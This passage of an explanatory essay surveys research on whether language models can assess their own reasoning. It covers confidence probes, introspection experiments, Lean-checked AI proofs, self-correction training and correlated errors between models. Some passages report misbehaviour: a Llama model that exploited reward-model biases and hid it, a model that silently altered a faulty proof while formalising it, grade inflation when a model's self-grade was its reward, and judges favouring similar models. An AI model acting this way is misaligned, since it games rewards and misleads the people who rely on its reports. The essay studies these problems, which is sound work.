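*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) later found that models contain more information about their errors than their self-assessments show. It compared asking a model this kind of question with using a probe trained on marked answers to recognise errors. Each method was scored on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect. For a small Mistral model answering general-knowledge questions, the probe scored 0.85 and the model's own verdict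 0.74. On maths problems, the scores were 0.92 and 0.60.

Even 0.85 may not be enough for Agolli's purposes. A yes-or-no signal would reach 0.85 if it were present in 85% of the well-founded cases and 15% of the ill-founded ones. An agent that relied on it for all thousand warnings would keep 85 good conclusions and 135 bad ones, for a score of −50. With a graded signal, the agent could do better by keeping only the conclusions with the strongest readings.

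When tested on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on, the probes also rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities of the words in the answer. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to recognise different kinds of error. These were good at identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers, scoring 0.84 to 0.90, but much worse at identifying questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, scoring 0.59 to 0.67. A faulty standard tends to produce the second kind of error.

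*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gap for worked solutions to maths problems. On new problems, the probe scored 0.95 for one small model, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. The probe scored lower on four other models, between 0.72 and 0.85.

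It is less clear that anyone can use such a signal to correct a model. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among 30 answers to each question, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question. But when Yuan and colleagues had their probe choose among solutions, it did worse than a majority vote. Asking the model to retry raised accuracy by only one percentage point, even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed another attempt.

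### Does the signal affect what a model keeps?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its response to a challenge. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence by the probability it gave its choice. They then told Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. This second model was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its stated accuracy.

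When Gemma could no longer see its first answer, its behaviour changed sharply at a certain level of confidence. Below that level it usually switched, and above it usually didn't. An ideal reasoner who receives contrary advice on a two-way choice should switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
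|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, but Gemma still switched to such an adviser's answer when it was 70% confident in its own. Showing Gemma its first answer reduced how often contrary advice changed that answer, from 85% of the time to 39%.

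This is good evidence that an internal signal helps determine which answers a model keeps under challenge. But the adviser offered a rival answer, whereas Agolli's evaluator indicates only that the agent's reasoning is probably defective. A model might respond differently to that kind of challenge.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, directly changed the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer and, while it worked, added a pattern to its internal activity taken from cases of high or low confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence one. The signal therefore had a large effect on behaviour, but it wasn't a good guide to which answers were right. The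 model's internal activity just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.59.

### Can the self-assessment use it too?

Two of these studies suggest that a model's stated confidence, which is one form of self-assessment, is connected to the process that determines whether it keeps an answer. In the experiment on declining questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict whether each of the four models would answer or decline, even after accounting for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

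Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, then tested eight models. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later chose whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. In Gemma 4, a probe of the internal activity just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting the later choice, but only about 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct.

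If these results hold more widely, a model's stated confidence mostly restates its readiness to stand by an answer, which makes it more like Agolli's echo than an independent judgment. But models don't always act on their stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often models declined to answer, though declining more often would have greatly reduced their penalties.

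Other experiments test more generally whether models can report on their internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity associated with a known concept to a model's activity during a conversation, then asked the model about its internal state. The model's report could then be checked against the added concept. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, correctly identified the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions.

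Detection depends heavily on how the experimenters ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that anyone had added a concept. After they showed it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a small amount of fine-tuning has raised detection to as much as 95.5%. A self-assessment may therefore gain access to information it doesn't use by default, which makes Agolli's proposal to share the signal more practical.

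Passing these tests doesn't require much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they disturbed its first layer and 37.7% when they disturbed a later one, compared with 11.1% by chance. A simple probe could identify the sentence nearly every time, and it beat chance even in an untrained network with random weights. A model could therefore pass by detecting the obvious trace the disturbance leaves, without being able to inspect its reasoning.

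### Describing habits learned in training

Models can also report some of their own tendencies. Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted it better than other models trained on the same records of that behaviour, which suggests they had some information about themselves that the records did not contain. According to Agolli, this worked only on simple tasks.

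In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, and found that the models could describe the tendency without being trained to do so. This is the best evidence against a strict separation between what training puts into a model and what the model can report. If a model could describe its standards of evidence in the same way, auditors would at least know what to examine.

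But such reports are unreliable without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a range of unusual habits and asked them about their behaviour. The models described the right habit less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on many models whose habits they knew. With the adapter, the largest model (14 billion weights) described the right habit 77% of the time in tests on habits that weren't in the adapter's training.

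The adapter did less well at finding a purpose behind several habits. One Llama model had learned dozens of ways to exploit a reward model's biases, and had learned to hide this. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with two without it. It never reported the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Similarly, a model might report that it recommended the herbal extract after one study and a diet after another without identifying the rule behind both. A model that identified the rule would still have to judge whether it was sound.

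### What no study has shown

Agolli acknowledges that this research doesn't establish the full pattern in any current system. Most of it measures whether an answer is correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. These can differ because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a true conclusion. No study has shown that such a signal both determines what a model keeps after a credible warning and is unavailable to the model's self-assessment.

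Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, come closer to measuring soundness. They planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect the corrupted chains. The probes scored above 0.98 on this task but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, so they could detect a defect in the reasoning separately from its effect on the answer. But the researchers had planted the defects, and the experiment didn't test whether the models used this information when someone challenged their conclusions.

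Agolli suggests a two-part test. Researchers would first change the internal signal without changing the evaluator's warning or record. If the self-assessment lacks access to the signal, the agent should change which conclusions it keeps, but its self-assessments should stay the same. Researchers would then change the evaluator's record but not the signal. The self-assessments should now change, but the agent should still keep the conclusions with a strong signal.

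Kumaran changed how often Gemma 4 withheld its answers by altering activity linked to its stated confidence. This shows that existing techniques can change a model's confidence, but the first part of the test may well fail. If the same internal state produces both the withholding and the stated confidence, changing the signal would change the self-assessment too, and conflicts like the software agent's would be rare.

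## Mathematical proofs and other checks from outside the model

Agolli's example assumed that verification always gives the right answer. In mathematics, a computer can come close to that. A proof assistant is a program that checks, step by step, a proof written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean, the proof assistant used for the AI results below, at Microsoft in 2013 (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). It was originally meant to prove that computer code was correct.

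A proof in Lean has four stages:

1. The writer, a person or a language model, supplies definitions, often from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked.
2. The writer states the theorem in terms of those definitions.
3. The writer gives a proof, which Lean expands into a chain of elementary steps.
4. A small core program, the kernel, compares each step with fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

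Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step and lets the writer add axioms, so a reviewer has to confirm that the finished proof relies on neither.

Lean forces writers to deal with details that people skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a well-known proof about randomised algorithms, which needs nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1 for inputs of length n. If k is 2, this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. Nobody bothers with such short inputs on paper, but anyone writing the proof in Lean has to treat them separately.

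### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that can be computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger tables, each quantity still combines products that take one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A shortcut for the determinant avoids computing them one by one, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

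Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the conjecture in terms of algebraic circuits, which are computations that use only addition and multiplication and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the determinant and other families of polynomials with circuits of polynomial size, meaning that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP contains the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n table needs a circuit of size at least

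2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c and all large n. A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n). The exponent in Anthropic's bound is c(log n)^(1/3) times log n, and c(log n)^(1/3) eventually exceeds any fixed k, so the circuit outgrows every polynomial. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough.

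Both proofs come with Lean versions, of about 73,000 lines from Anthropic and 440,000 from OpenAI, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Aaronson says that these certify the proofs to a level well beyond what a journal would normally demand. A model that reviews its own proof may approve a bad step because it finds the step convincing, but Lean's kernel would reject it. The length of a proof also matters much less, because nobody has to read every line to know that each step follows. The AI-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

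### Whether the theorem says what was meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

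Suppose someone formalising VP ≠ VNP chose a number system in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which has small circuits. Every attempt to prove that the permanent needs large circuits would fail, because no proof of a false statement would pass the checker, and the mistake would be discovered. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the definition of a circuit didn't allow intermediate results to be reused, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of computation, and a valid proof of it would pass without settling Valiant's conjecture.

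Someone who knows Lean can usually find such mistakes by reading the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. That isn't always quick. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the post, the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the company Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is better evidence than Roxanne's ten matches, since a wrong definition might well have made the theorem false and the proof impossible. It would be weaker if the system could change the definitions until it found a proof.

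A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn over a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches.

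Even when a theorem is true, the written argument for it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who had written the faulty proof and saw only that Lean accepted the model's version might think their own reasoning was sound.

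The same researchers found mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version of it requires five. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. The mismatches matter to someone who wants to rely on the paper's intermediate steps.

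A reader, who may be a model, has to compare the formal proof with the written one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's paper refuting the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are. According to the article, the paper states that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models compared it with the printed version. Lean's kernel checks the formal proof independently of those models, but the comparison with the printed version depends on them.

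Lean also takes any added axioms as given. If a model wrote "a treatment with one published positive study works" as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof that the migraine extract works, because the deduction would be valid even though the standard of evidence is faulty.

### Training a model to correct itself

A model can't use Lean's kernel in every conversation, but developers can use outside answers during training to improve the checks it later makes alone. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Aviral Kumar, Vincent Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a method called SCoRe that does this. The model answered a problem and then revised its answer, and its reward depended on how its answers compared with the correct one.

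Simply rewarding both answers did not work well, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then not change it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards good revisions while keeping the model's first answers close to what they were before. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for the reverse.

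On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were:

| | First answer right | Revised answer right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30% | 10% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2% | 15% |

Most of the improvement in revision came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model had been treating a request for review as a sign that its answer was wrong. That habit is plausibly a faulty standard of evidence, and training on problems with known answers corrected it. After training, the model could revise well on similar problems without being given the answers. But SCoRe used maths and programming, where an answer key or a test program could supply the reward, so it doesn't show that the model would become better at reviewing medical evidence.

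A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to compare. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, grades whole proofs written in ordinary language:

1. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound apart from minor faults, or 0 for seriously flawed. DeepSeek trained a grader to predict these scores and describe the faults.
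2. A grader could give a flawed proof the right score while describing faults that weren't there. Experts therefore also assessed the grader's reports, and DeepSeek trained a further model to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score.
3. The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and a review of it. Its reward was 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the review, which depended on how closely the model's own grade matched the grader's.

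Adding the check on the grader raised the quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The effect of the last step is easiest to see in the rewards themselves, assuming that the model's review has no other fault:

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
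| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for acknowledging this than for presenting a flawed proof as correct. In the experiment by Africa and Ting, the model's grade was the reward, so the model could increase its reward by inflating the grade. Here an inflated grade reduces the reward, as long as the grader notices the fault in the proof.

The finished model could write proofs, then repeatedly review and revise them. With a large amount of computing power, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

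The experts' marks corrected the model's standard for what counts as a complete proof, and its habit of overrating its own work. In the last two rounds of training, however, DeepSeek replaced the experts with automatic labels. The grader reviewed each proof many times, and another set of reviews checked any fault it reported. This is safer than a simple majority vote because a fault could count even if most of the first reviews had missed it. But if the grader had learned from the experts' marks to overlook a certain kind of gap, repeated reviews would tend to overlook it too.

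Outside mathematics, the closest equivalent is the training by Igoe and colleagues, which used the outcomes of biological experiments as labels. To correct the rule that one positive study is enough, developers would similarly need a record of which treatments later succeeded in proper trials.

### Is a second model an outside check?

Developers often use a second model to check the first. This is an outside check by the definition at the start, because the first model's judgement doesn't determine the second model's verdict. Its usefulness depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

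In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If questions had four options and models picked wrong answers at random, the figure would be a third. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

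Accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed one in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025):

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and random, they should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² / 3, or 81.3%, of questions. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.36, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A model's preference for its own answers therefore extends, in a weaker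 form, to those of similar models.

The next table shows how shared errors affect a check. It assumes that both models are right on 80% of four-option questions. In the middle row, the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those. Only the 60% figure comes from an experiment.

| Second model | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are right | First model's errors exposed by disagreement |
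|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 65% | 98% | 93% |
| Errors correlated | 76% | 92% | 70% |
| Always gives the same answer | 100% | 80% | 0% |

In the middle row, the second model still exposes most of the errors, but 8% of the answers the models agree on are wrong, while someone who assumed their errors were independent would expect only 2%. The table averages over all questions, so the last row is the relevant one for questions where both models learned the same faulty standard.

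Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) raise a stronger objection in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They hold that a claim gains support only from new observations or from new rules of inference that something outside the model has validated, such as a mathematical derivation. A database query can supply an observation, and Lean applies validated rules, but another language model only produces a further claim. Yet much agent software records any tool's output as an observation, even if the "tool" is a language model with a title such as "risk expert". An agent can then treat its claim as established because another model agreed with it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering and argue that a better second model wouldn't solve the problem.

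They are right about the record-keeping. If a "medical expert" tool tells the model that the migraine extract works, the model has gained no new data about the 24 patients, and a log that lists the reply as an observation is misleading. But the argument goes too far if it means that the reply is worthless as evidence. The tool is a second model, and it may have learned from text about trials without comparison groups that the first model didn't learn from. Its reply supports the claim to the extent that it would have been less likely to give that reply if the claim were false. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The studies of correlated errors suggest that a second model's reply is usually some evidence, but weaker than it would be if the two models' errors were independent.

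### Research proposals with no answer key

Some judgements have neither a proof checker nor a known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one such judgement, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. To get labels that people would mostly agree on, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident, which left 92 pairs.

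The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

Models do much better at safety research when something other than opinion determines the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on AI development problems, and their score depended on how much computing they needed to match an expert's result. The best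 model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This contrast could mean either that models judge research ideas badly or that the experts' labels are a poor guide to good research. TASTE is an outside check on a model because the model doesn't influence the labels, but an outside check can have a faulty standard too.

The experts' agreement doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that the label and another researcher's choice are each right with probability r, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

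r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77

which is true if r is 0.87. It is equally true if r is 0.13. Most people would reasonably assume that safety researchers do better than chance, but that assumption comes from outside the agreement data. The researchers' errors are unlikely to be independent either, because they read the same papers and discuss the same ideas. The discussion stage may have let them share good reasons, or it may have led some to defer to others. Selecting confident judgements raises agreement, but Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium, that confidence isn't credibility, applies here as well.

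A better test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced more useful results, though someone would still have to decide what counts as useful. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used an easier test, in which models wrote proposals based on the research literature as of 2025 and the proposals were compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far short on specific methods. Publication is a more public standard than a panel's opinion, but it records what researchers chose to work on, so a model will lose marks for proposing a good idea that the whole field is neglecting.
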